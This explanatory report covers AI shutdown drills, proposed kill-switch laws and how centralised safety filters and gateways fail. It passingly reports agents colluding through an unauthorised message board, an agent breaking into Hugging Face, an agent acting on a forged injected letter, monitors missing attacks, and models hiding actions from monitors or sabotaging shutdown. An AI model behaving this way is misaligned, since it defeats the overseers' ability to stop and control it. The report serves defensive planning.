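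Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill" before an agent gets access to any system. Staff order the agent to stop, then check that it can no longer reach the systems and has stopped all activity. They should do this with agents working as a team, because a drill with one agent would not show whether the others take over its work. In OpenAI's July tests, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board.

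The insurer could run the drill on a copy of its system with invented customer records, and measure:

- the time from the alert to the decision to stop;
- the time from the decision to the last model output, the last tool call and the last network connection;
- which scripts, sub-agents and open sessions survived;
- whether anything had restarted an hour later;
- how much unrelated work stopped;
- what happened when staff disconnected the permit authority or blocked the stop command.

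Some drills should begin with no warning to staff and no announced alarm. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did. Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring support his point. Across ten trials, the monitoring never caught half of the 40 simulated attacks and caught only eight every time, according to Axios. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that estimate with hindsight.

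Safety engineers have a simple way to decide how often to test. If a switch silently breaks λ times a year on average, and staff test it every T years and repair it at once, it will be out of order for a fraction of about

λT / 2

of the time, because a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. A switch that breaks once every two years would be out of order about 6% of the time with quarterly tests, 2% with monthly tests and 0.5% with weekly ones. The estimate assumes that each test finds every fault. Software changes can also break a switch between scheduled tests, so the insurer should repeat the drill whenever it changes the harness, the gateway or the agent's permissions.

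Ending a test run causes almost no disruption, so the insurer could automate that drill and run it every night. It could cut the link to the model once a month. Scaling a whole service to zero disrupts more people and may have to wait for planned maintenance, perhaps twice a year. These intervals are a starting point, and the insurer should shorten or lengthen them based on the drill results.

### Restarting safely

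A restart can cause its own incident. OpenAI traced a disruption of about 30 minutes to a protective mechanism that had paused some scheduling of its computing capacity. During the pause, other systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes took effect at once and temporarily removed several inference engines from service.

The insurer's agent may likewise have a queue of record changes that were correct at two in the morning but are wrong by nine. Staff should save the logs, then discard the queue and work out the changes again from current records. They should close the gap that the agent used and issue new credentials, since the old ones may be among the copied files. The agent can then return with read-only access to records and without its former network access. After its September incident, OpenAI similarly resumed training on 1 October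 with its models cut off from the internet.

The insurer should bring agents back a few at a time, with someone watching who can stop them again. It should also start a new run instead of restoring the saved one. If a forged letter caused the agent to copy the files, the saved conversation still contains that letter, and the model would read it again on its first call.

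## Who may order a shutdown, and what do laws require?

The insurer does not need permission to stop its own agent. Law matters when the organisation that runs a model has not built a way to stop it or does not want to stop it. In early December 2026, no federal law in the United States required an AI kill switch, and the European Union's rule on stopping high-risk AI systems had not yet taken effect. The table compares that rule with three American bills.

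| Text | Status | What must be stoppable | Who decides | Where the control must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but applies from December 2027 at the earliest | A high-risk AI system in use | Staff the deployer assigns to oversee it | In the system or with the deployer |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Training, and models the developer controls | Developer; cloud company for its customers' machines | Partly with the host operator |
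| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | A model, and access to it | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security | Not specified |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate | Advanced models sold in the United States | The company | Installed by the developer |

### The EU's stop button

Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mostly on what a system is for. The category includes software that screens job applicants or prices life and health insurance. The insurer's address agent would probably not be included.

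The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to override its output and interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For example, if an underwriter stopped the insurer's pricing system, unfinished quotations could go to her instead of to customers.

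The duty applies to the system, which is narrower than the model. A button that ends the insurer's pricing run could satisfy it while the same model keeps running for thousands of other companies. The supplier can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to put in place. Neither option requires a separate machine or separate administrators, so a button in the harness could comply even if the harness and the model share a server. Article 15, on robustness, mentions "fail-safe plans", but only as one method a supplier may choose.

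Public authorities have slower powers. National regulators can order a company to withdraw a dangerous system and give it up to 15 working days to comply. The European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine a developer that refuses.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

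### California's two attempts

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping a model's training, the model itself and any modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them, so the requirement would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would have decided when to order a shutdown, although the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an order.

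The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models" under a customer's control, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This would have given a second kill switch to an organisation with its own staff and direct authority over the machines.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A law he signed in 2025, SB 53, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require a kill switch.

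On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide. The panel must consider a kill switch as one option, according to The Indian Express (2026). NDTV Profit reports that Newsom wants independent tests of emergency shutoffs, but that it is unclear whether company executives or regulators would activate them. Independent testing would not ensure that a switch is independent of the model's host, because a switch running on that host could pass a test under normal conditions and still fail when the host does. The panel does not appear to have published any recommendations yet.

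### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model's inference, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut it down completely. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It covers models whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a model to others, through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company doesn't need to have trained the model to meet these conditions, so a cloud company could qualify as well as a developer.

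The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider graduated measures, which could begin with slowing the model down or giving it less computing power. Stronger measures include disabling one of the model's capabilities, suspending it or shutting it down. The department could also make companies move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But it would only have to consider this scheme, so the final rules could require less.

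After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act in an emergency. The department must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Unintended conduct by a model qualifies if it kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. An incident can also qualify before anyone is hurt, for instance if a model hides its actions from a monitor, sabotages a shutdown instruction or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that last condition could cover an ordinary prompt injection, because an agent that follows injected instructions is pursuing someone else's goal.

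Under the proposed US AI Kill Switch Act, a shutdown order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company carries out the order, and officials get no direct access to its servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. The company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance, for example through an audit or inspection. The bill sets no maximum time for stopping the model.

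Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. That maximum is about 15 times what a company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns from the model in a day, but about 15% of a day's revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year. The larger company might decide to pay while it fights the order in court.

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. It covers only incidents outside "structured testing", but the break-in began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes.

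The Department of War feared that Anthropic could shut down Claude inside the department's closed networks, but Anthropic told the courts that it cannot. The bill has no military exemption, so if the rules covered those copies of Claude, Anthropic might have to build a switch that could shut them down.

### Rival bills

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but leave its activation to the companies. On 16 September, he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that fellow Republican Senator Rand Paul objected and proposed a committee to study the risks. The Senate therefore did not vote on the bill, although NDTV Profit describes it as rejected. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced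 a House bill with the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines that phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the Secretary could act before any incident. The power would also cover models that a company is still testing privately.

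Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a bill that would ban AI systems with dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands", according to the Office of Sen. Sanders. A ban avoids relying on a kill switch that the model might defeat, but regulators would need a test that detects such abilities before the model uses them.

### After the November elections

Congress had passed none of these bills by the end of November. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January. If that fails, he will have to introduce the bill again.

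His position has improved because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November and will take control of the chamber in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moran will co-chair a new cross-party caucus on AI safety, and that Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte.

President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if all members voted. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but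 considers their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Mistaken and political shutdowns

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials were "far more likely" to misuse the power than to solve an emergency with it. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum, when they might otherwise have competed on safety.

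The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War gives the first concern some weight, since a district court found that the government had punished the company for public criticism. The AI Kill Switch Act offers some protection by requiring the Secretary to report each order to Congress and allowing the company to ask a federal appeals court to review it. But a company that asks the department to reconsider could wait five days for an answer, and the order stays in force during that time. A mistaken order could therefore make a model that a hospital depends on unavailable for most of a week.

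Officials may already have less specific powers. Lieu says in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article on his website, that the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models. A law with defined triggers and a right to appeal could be safer than improvised use of those powers, although the bill would not repeal them.

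Kennedy's bill avoids the risk of political orders by keeping the government out of the decision. But a company loses money when it shuts down its own model, so its managers may wait too long. Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" for this reason. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that even under Lieu's bill, the government would depend on private companies to cooperate.

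Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature because AI models cannot yet take over computers and resist shutdown, Giella reports. He would prefer mandatory monitoring. His argument applies less well to failures of the switch itself, such as when an OpenAI research run did not stop automatically in September. Kennedy calls his bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, and he rejected Paul's committee because another study could cause more delay.

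### Dependent services and distant copies

Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The revenue and cost thresholds in Lieu's bill would exclude most such products, but a product built on a covered model would still stop working if that model were shut down. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies face the greater risk because they are likely to depend on the same few models. Moving them to an earlier version, as Lieu's bill allows, would help only if that version did not have the same fault.

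Critics also point out that large models run in many data centres across several countries. This is a serious obstacle to cutting the power, but less so for a developer that can withdraw a model from all its servers with one change of settings. The American bills address companies, so a US developer would have to stop its servers abroad too. An amendment in the UK Parliament instead provides for shutting down data centres, but the operator could continue to serve the model from another country.

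Copies beyond the developer's reach are harder to deal with. Lieu's bill covers hosted services, so it would not cover a developer that only publishes weights or a criminal who runs them at home. It could cover a company that earns enough from hosting a published model, but only for that company's own service. Lieu bases his case for urgency on models whose weights companies keep private. In an August interview republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), he said that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. A shutdown duty can work for those models as long as nobody has stolen the weights.

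### Placement in the texts

SB 1047 was the most specific about placement, because it called for cloud companies to have their own shutdown switch. But it left engineers to decide whether that switch should use a separate network or separate administrators. Article 14 allows a control to be built into the system or held by the deployer, without ranking the two options.

The AI Kill Switch Act does not require the switch to be independent of the model or its host. But it treats a model that subverts "a monitoring or shutdown mechanism" as a covered incident, so the government could respond after a switch had failed in this way. Press accounts of the AI Emergency Button Act do not mention independence either. The Stop Rogue AI Act, another bipartisan House bill, comes closer, as it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for how to monitor agents,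 revoke their access and protect organisations with several layers of security.

Under Lieu's bill, Homeland Security could specify where the switch should go in its rules or in the voluntary shutdown standards it must also publish. The rules are due 90 days after the bill becomes law, and the standards after 180. A company could therefore comply with the rules by putting a switch on the model's own host, and three months later the department could recommend moving it elsewhere.

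## When does centralising safety functions create a single point of failure?

Neither Article 14 nor the American bills specify whether one kill switch may serve many agents or whether filters and logs should be separate. Suppose the insurer now has agents for claims, customer records and payments. It can give each agent its own safety layers or send all their traffic through one shared gateway.

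### The case for one gateway

With a shared gateway, the insurer writes each rule once. If three teams maintain three filters, one will eventually miss an update. The gateway also puts every agent's actions in one log, so an investigator can notice that two agents have contacted the same strange address. The engineer on call can stop everything from one place.

LiteLLM, a widely available gateway program that connects applications to many companies' models, is marketed partly on centralised control. LiteLLM (2026) describes "one control plane" for agents, models and tools, which ties access, credentials, spending and audit records to whoever made each request.

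Central services can also react quickly. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, sends new data to its bot detector every few minutes because attackers keep changing their methods.

A shared service becomes a single point of failure when nothing else can do its job after it fails. It can fail in three ways:

- It stops working, and all the agents either stop too or continue unchecked.
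- It keeps working but makes the same wrong decision for every agent.
- An attacker takes it over, along with everything it controls.

### Adding up the downtime

Suppose the clerk's address change needs five services: the login system, the gateway, the filter, the tool broker and the model. Each works 99.9% of the time, and their failures are independent. The chance that all five are working is

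0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995.

For the remaining 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours, the clerk cannot make the change. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of services.

| Services that must all work | Downtime a year at 99.9% each | Downtime a year at 99.99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 hours | 53 minutes |
| 3 | 26 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 5 | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 | 87 hours | 8.8 hours |

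If the filter fails open, the clerk loses only the 35 hours caused by the other four services, but the agent runs unfiltered for about 9 hours a year.

Centralising can reduce the downtime. If the insurer merges the login system, gateway, filter and broker into one program that works 99.9% of the time, the clerk depends on two services instead of five and loses about 18 hours a year. But if that program fails, all the protections in it fail together.

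A spare copy of the filter helps more. Both copies are down at once for about half a minute a year if they fail independently, but the formula reliability engineers use gives about 53 minutes if a tenth of each copy's failures have a common cause. A bad rule sent to both copies is a common cause, so a spare that receives every update when the original does offers little protection against bad ones.

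Sharing a filter also makes outages simultaneous. If a thousand companies each run their own filter with 99.9% availability, about one filter is down at any time. If they all share one filter with the same availability, they all lose it during the same 9 hours a year. The average company has no more downtime, but an attacker who learns of the outage can choose among a thousand unprotected targets. If the filter fails closed, customers can't switch to a competitor that shares it, because the competitor's service has stopped too.

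### Google Cloud's policy checker

Google Cloud rents computing power, storage and software to other companies. A component called Service Control helps check that each request to these services is authorised and within the customer's quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's full report on how this component failed.

On 29 May 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. It released the code region by region as a precaution, but the faulty part ran only when a policy called for it, and none did yet. On 12 June, an automated update added a policy with blank fields, which Google's database copied around the world within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields, crashed in every region, and crashed again after restarting.

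Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Google had built a "red button" for switching off the new check, and within 40 minutes it had switched the check off everywhere. Smaller regions recovered first. In a large region in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Google (2025) reports that the whole incident lasted three hours and affected more than 70 cloud products, including the Gemini models, access management, logging and monitoring. Google's public status page also went down, so Google did not post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that monitoring too.

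Google promised to copy such data gradually and to keep new features switched off until it had tried them on a small scale. It also decided that Service Control should fail open. This makes sense for a quota, where the worst likely result is that some customers use too much for a few hours, but it would be much riskier for a permission check.

### Cloudflare's bot-detection file

Cloudflare's bot detector is a machine-learning model that scores every request by how likely it is to come from a program rather than a person. The model relies on a file that lists the traits, or features, it should consider. On 18 November 2025, this file disrupted much of Cloudflare's network (Cloudflare, 2025).

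At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the feature file then began returning duplicate rows. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that read it had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed on machines throughout the network.

For a while, the network kept recovering and failing again because Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and each new version was good or bad depending on which part of the database supplied the data. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page also went down. That page ran on another company's equipment, and its failure turned out to be a coincidence.

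Major disruption lasted from about 11:20 until 14:30, when engineers finished replacing the bad file with an earlier one. The last services recovered at 17:06. During the outage, most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel because the login page depended on another Cloudflare product that had failed. A company that wanted to turn off the bot detector for its own website might have been unable to reach the setting.

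Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash. It appeared to be running, but it gave every request to these customers' websites a bot score of zero, so websites with rules against bots turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors.

Cloudflare has since promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from outside the company, and to add more switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network.

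### CrowdStrike's security update

CrowdStrike, which now sells the AI Kill Switch, also makes security software that runs on its customers' computers. The software, called a sensor, looks for signs of attack and receives new detection rules from CrowdStrike over the internet.

Some of these rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), tests missed the mismatch because the early rules accepted any value in the 21st position, so the sensor never read it. On 19 July 2024, a new rule required a particular value in that position. CrowdStrike's checking program was also designed for 21 inputs, so it approved the rule. When sensors tried to read the missing input, they crashed Windows, because part of the sensor runs in the operating system's kernel.

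CrowdStrike released the rule at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes it reached 8.5 million Windows devices, by a Microsoft estimate that Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*. Withdrawing the rule protected computers that had not yet received it, but the others took much longer to recover. About 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

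CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but that choice did not cover detection rules. The company now releases rules in stages too, and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

A safety function can have a single point of failure even when no central server handles its traffic. CrowdStrike's sensors made their decisions locally, on millions of separate computers, but they failed together because the company wrote the rules for all of them and sent out a bad one before anyone noticed the fault.

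### From online services to AI filters

These were failures of ordinary online services, so they are only analogies for AI safety layers. But Google has had a closely related failure in an AI filter. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 a configuration change disrupted "a safety filtering service that supports all Gemini models". For some requests, the change triggered code that reduced the service's capacity.

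For 1 hour and 58 minutes, an unusually large share of requests to Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI service returned errors. Customers who had paid for reserved capacity got errors too. The outage spread to Google products built on Gemini, including a customer-support AI agent. Google's monitoring raised an alarm after 17 minutes, and engineers reversed the change and added capacity.

The filter in effect failed closed, at least for the requests that returned errors. If it had been set to fail open, anyone who found out which requests overloaded it could have used them to remove the filter for everyone else.

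In all four cases, the immediate trigger was a change to data or settings. Google and CrowdStrike had both released the underlying code in stages, then sent the data that exposed its faults almost everywhere at once. A company could make the same mistake with an AI filter by testing a new classifier for weeks but letting staff edit its threshold, list of blocked phrases or written policy in an afternoon. With a classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard, a change to the written policy needs the same care as a change to the software.

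Agents may make an overload worse. A person who sees an error may give up or wait, but an agent's harness can retry within a second, and thousands of other harnesses may do the same.

The analogy is weakest for errors that nobody notices. A crash produces complaints within minutes, and so does a filter that blocks innocent users. But if an engineer sets a threshold too high, the filter keeps running but lets more dangerous requests through, and no customer will complain. A shared AI filter could therefore probably keep making the same wrong decision for longer than the outages lasted.

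### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, a public site from which Python programmers download packages. The altered versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the malicious code was designed to steal:

- the settings in which programs often store their keys
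- keys for logging in to servers
- credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts
- access tokens for Kubernetes
- database passwords

The code encrypted whatever it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed either version to replace every secret on the machine.

Some people could have installed the malicious code without choosing LiteLLM, because other packages, such as agent frameworks, download LiteLLM automatically. LiteLLM's developers believe the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner they used when building the software. A shared package service was also involved in OpenAI's July incident.

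A gateway needs a key for every model provider it uses, and a tool broker needs the passwords for the databases and payment systems behind it. An attacker who controls either one may be able to read conversations, use the tools directly and switch off checks for many agents at once. Keeping passwords away from agents is still sensible, because an attacker who hijacks an agent then finds none to steal. But it gathers the passwords in one place, which needs stronger protection than any single agent.

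Logs can expose keys. A week before the attack, LiteLLM found that the log could include a caller's key in readable form when some customer-written filters returned a full copy of a request. Administrators could see the key in the spending records, and so could anyone with access to the company's monitoring system.

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stricter checks. On 21 October, the new process built, signed and published another malicious version, 1.107.0, which could steal credentials and load tools for running an attacker's commands. A signature check wouldn't have protected customers, because the signature was genuine. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs, had been safe in March, but the October version reached the container registries too.

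Customers who stayed on an older version were safe both times, but not updating has its own risks. In March, LiteLLM recommended version 1.82.6 or earlier as safe. It later disclosed a serious flaw in how the gateway checked keys, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A company that followed the March advice and then stopped updating could have been running a vulnerable gateway.

The insurer can limit what a thief could get from one break-in by running separate brokers for payments and customer records, each with its own passwords. It can also restrict the gateway to approved addresses. That would probably have blocked the upload in March, unless an administrator had approved the attacker's address by mistake.

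### Keeping a fault small

Dividing the service into cells can contain a failure. Each cell has its own servers, database and copy of the rules, and serves only some of the users. If one cell fails, its users may move to the others, so every cell needs spare capacity. Three equal cells can each be at most two-thirds full in normal times, while ten can each be up to 90% full, but the operator then has ten systems to maintain.

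Cells that look independent can also fail together if they share software and sensors. On 20 October 2026, a cable fault cut the power to a Google data centre in Britain. The backup generators did not start because the main and standby controllers ran the same program and read the same sensors, which detected voltage on a line that engineers had disconnected for repairs.

The data centre's batteries ran out, and one of the region's three zones lost power. Its traffic moved to the other two and overloaded them, while some regional services kept calling components in the failed zone. Customers who had never used that zone also got errors, and the main disruption lasted more than six hours.

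Staged updates limit how many cells a bad rule can reach. Suppose the insurer sends a new rule to 1% of its traffic for an hour, then to 10% for another hour, then to the rest. If the rule crashes the filter, somebody watching the first stage can stop the rollout while only 1% of traffic is affected. However, staging also makes most agents wait two hours for an urgent fix, and attackers may learn from the early release. LiteLLM plans to give customers its most severe fixes privately before publishing them, because attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a public fix into an attack.

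A staged rollout finds only the faults that appear during a stage. Google's new code reached every region without running, so the rollout did not expose its fault. Before each stage, the insurer should therefore test the filter on known attacks and harmless requests, including some that trigger the new rule, and compare the results with those from the old version. This would also reveal a threshold moved in the wrong direction.

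If a new set of rules fails to load, the filter can keep using the last set that worked. Cloudflare's engineers restored an earlier file by hand, a task they turned to at 13:37 and finished at 14:30. Software that rejected the oversized file and kept the old one could have avoided the crash. But old rules miss new attacks, and an attacker who can block updates can keep the filter out of date. The filter should raise an alarm when it rejects an update, and the insurer should set a limit, perhaps a day, on how long the filter may use old rules. After that, the insurer should treat the filter as failed.

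The insurer can also write its policy centrally but enforce it locally. Each tool broker keeps a signed copy of the policy and applies it without contacting the centre. If the central service goes down, updates and reports are late, but the checks continue. This keeps most of the benefits of centralising, since there is still one policy and the logs end up in one place. However, a withdrawn permission remains valid until every broker has received the change, and an administrator on a broker's machine could alter the local copy. Local enforcement also needs staged updates, as CrowdStrike's outage showed.

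Stop orders should not go through stages, because the delay would defeat their purpose. The insurer can send them over a separate channel that can halt agents but cannot change any rules. A mistaken or forged order could still stop every agent at once, but it couldn't make them run without checks.

Different kinds of detector reduce shared mistakes and may also avoid shared software faults. Macs and Linux computers with CrowdStrike's sensor kept working during the July 2024 outage. But if two filters each refuse 0.5% of harmless requests, and either one can block, together they may refuse up to 1%. If requests can pass only when both filters are working, downtime also increases. The insurer could instead keep a small set of fixed rules on the broker as a standby, much as Sha's design keeps a simple controller behind a complex one. While the main filter is down, the standby could allow address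 lookups and refuse payments to new accounts.

Recovery needs planning as well. Google's restarting programs overloaded their database, and at Cloudflare a backlog of login attempts made the control panel hard to reach again after engineers had fixed the original fault. The usual remedy is for each program to wait longer after each failed attempt, for example about 1, 2, 4, then 8 seconds, with some random variation so that they don't all return together. This delays individual agents a little but makes the service more likely to stay up.

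### Choosing to fail open or closed

Cloudflare's outage included examples of both choices. Its service for logging in to companies' internal applications failed closed, blocking everyone without an open session rather than letting anyone in unchecked. Its email filter lost one source of information and kept running with less accurate spam detection. Both results are reasonable because a stranger inside a company's systems can do much more harm than some extra spam.

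The insurer can make the choice by comparing two costs. The expected loss from an hour without the filter is

actions per hour × share that the filter would rightly have stopped × average loss from each.

If this is higher than the cost of stopping the agent for an hour, the filter should fail closed. It should also fail closed, whatever the averages are, if a single unchecked action could cause severe and irreversible harm.

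The table uses invented figures to apply the comparison to a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their policies and to an agent that pays claims.

| | Chatbot | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 2,000 replies | 100 payments |
| Share the filter would rightly stop | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average loss from each | $200 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss per unfiltered hour | $40 | $2,000 |
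| Cost of stopping for an hour | $1,500 | $300 |
| Choice | Fail open | Fail closed |

A filter with 99.9% uptime is down for about 9 hours a year. Over those hours, failing open would cost the insurer about $350 for the chatbot, compared with $13,000 for failing closed. For the payment agent, failing open would cost about $17,500 and failing closed about $2,600.

The share of harmful actions is the least certain number because it was measured during normal operation. Criminals who discover that a filter is down will send more attacks, and they may be able to cause the outage themselves. Running the chatbot without its filter would stop being the better choice if about 1 reply in 270 were harmful, nearly 40 times the normal rate. The insurer should therefore let the chatbot run unfiltered only for a limited time, perhaps 30 minutes, and then direct customers to the telephone. When the filter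 returns, it can check the replies sent in the meantime, and staff can correct any that misled a customer.

One product may need both fail-closed and fail-open filters. If the chatbot runs on a model that could give detailed help with a biological weapon, the filter against such answers must fail closed, because nobody can take the information back. The filter that keeps replies polite and on topic can fail open. If both filters run in the same program, the insurer has to separate them, or a fault in the politeness filter will either shut down the chatbot or disable the weapons filter.

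The payment agent doesn't have to stop completely either. It can still look up claims and prepare payments while the filter is down, as long as the broker holds the payments until the filter has checked them. The insurer might want to let small payments through, but an attacker could split a large theft into many small ones. The broker would need to limit the total and keep track of it without relying on the service that has failed.

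## How can a hosted model be diagnosed remotely?

Suppose the filter recovers, but the insurer's payment agent keeps preparing payments for the wrong amounts. The model runs on a cloud company's machines, which the insurer's engineers cannot access directly, so they have to diagnose the fault remotely. They can start with four questions.

| Question | Method | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
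| Is the model running? | Health signals | A model that answers promptly but badly |
| Is it the right model? | Remote attestation, output tests | Faults in approved software, occasional substitution |
| Is it behaving normally? | Test prompts, telemetry | Rare faults |
| What did it do? | Logs held elsewhere | Actions that nobody recorded, and the reasons for them |

### Health signals and a separate way in

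The simplest health signal is a heartbeat, a short message that a server sends every few seconds. If several fail to arrive, the monitor raises an alarm. A heartbeat only proves that the program sending it works, and a helper program may keep sending heartbeats after the inference process has frozen. Engineers should therefore also send a short prompt along the route that real requests take, and time the answer.

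A missing response is harder to interpret, because the host may have crashed, the link may have broken, or the monitor may have lost its own connection. Sending the same prompt from two unrelated networks helps distinguish these cases. If the request fails from everywhere, someone needs another way to reach the machines, and two large outages show that this can easily fail too.

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers ran a maintenance command that accidentally disconnected the company's data centres from one another. A bug in a checking tool let the command through. The servers that other computers use to find Facebook then withdrew their own routes from the internet because they had lost contact with the data centres. Facebook's sites were unreachable for about six hours. The fault also broke many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate it, and Facebook's out-of-band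 network was down too. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down.

The Canadian telephone and internet company Rogers had a similar problem on 8 July 2022. Its staff removed a filter from some routers' settings, and the resulting flood of routing data crashed the core of the network. More than 12 million customers lost service, many of them for about a day. The network that staff used to manage the equipment depended on the same core, so they lost access to the machines they needed to examine. Many of the staff also relied on Rogers for their own phone and internet service, and struggled to reach each other. They took about 14 hours to find the cause.

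Whoever runs the model's host needs a diagnostic connection from a different network company, with its own login system and its own way of looking up addresses. Facebook's experience suggests that a second network is not enough, so staff should occasionally disconnect the main one and check that they can still read the logs.

### Remote attestation

If the model is running, the engineers can next use remote attestation to check whether it is the model they are paying for. Remote attestation uses the host's hardware and relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Changing a single character in a file completely changes its hash.

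1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each piece of software computes the hash of the next piece before running it. A protected part of the processor combines that hash with the value it already holds and stores the result. Later software can add to the record but cannot erase it. For an AI service, the measurements must include the model's weights and settings.
2. **Challenge.** The insurer sends the machine a random number that it has never used before. This prevents the host from answering with an old statement.
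3. **Signature.** The processor signs the measurements and the random number with a secret key that stays inside the chip. A certificate from the chip's manufacturer lets the insurer confirm that the key belongs to genuine hardware.
4. **Comparison.** The insurer checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with the values that the developer has published for the approved version.

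A dishonest host could still have one correct machine answer the challenge and send the insurer's prompts to another. To prevent this, the signed statement should include the key the machine uses for its encrypted connections. The insurer can then make sure only the machine it has checked can read its prompts. The developer can publish a hash of the weights without revealing them, so the method also works for private models.

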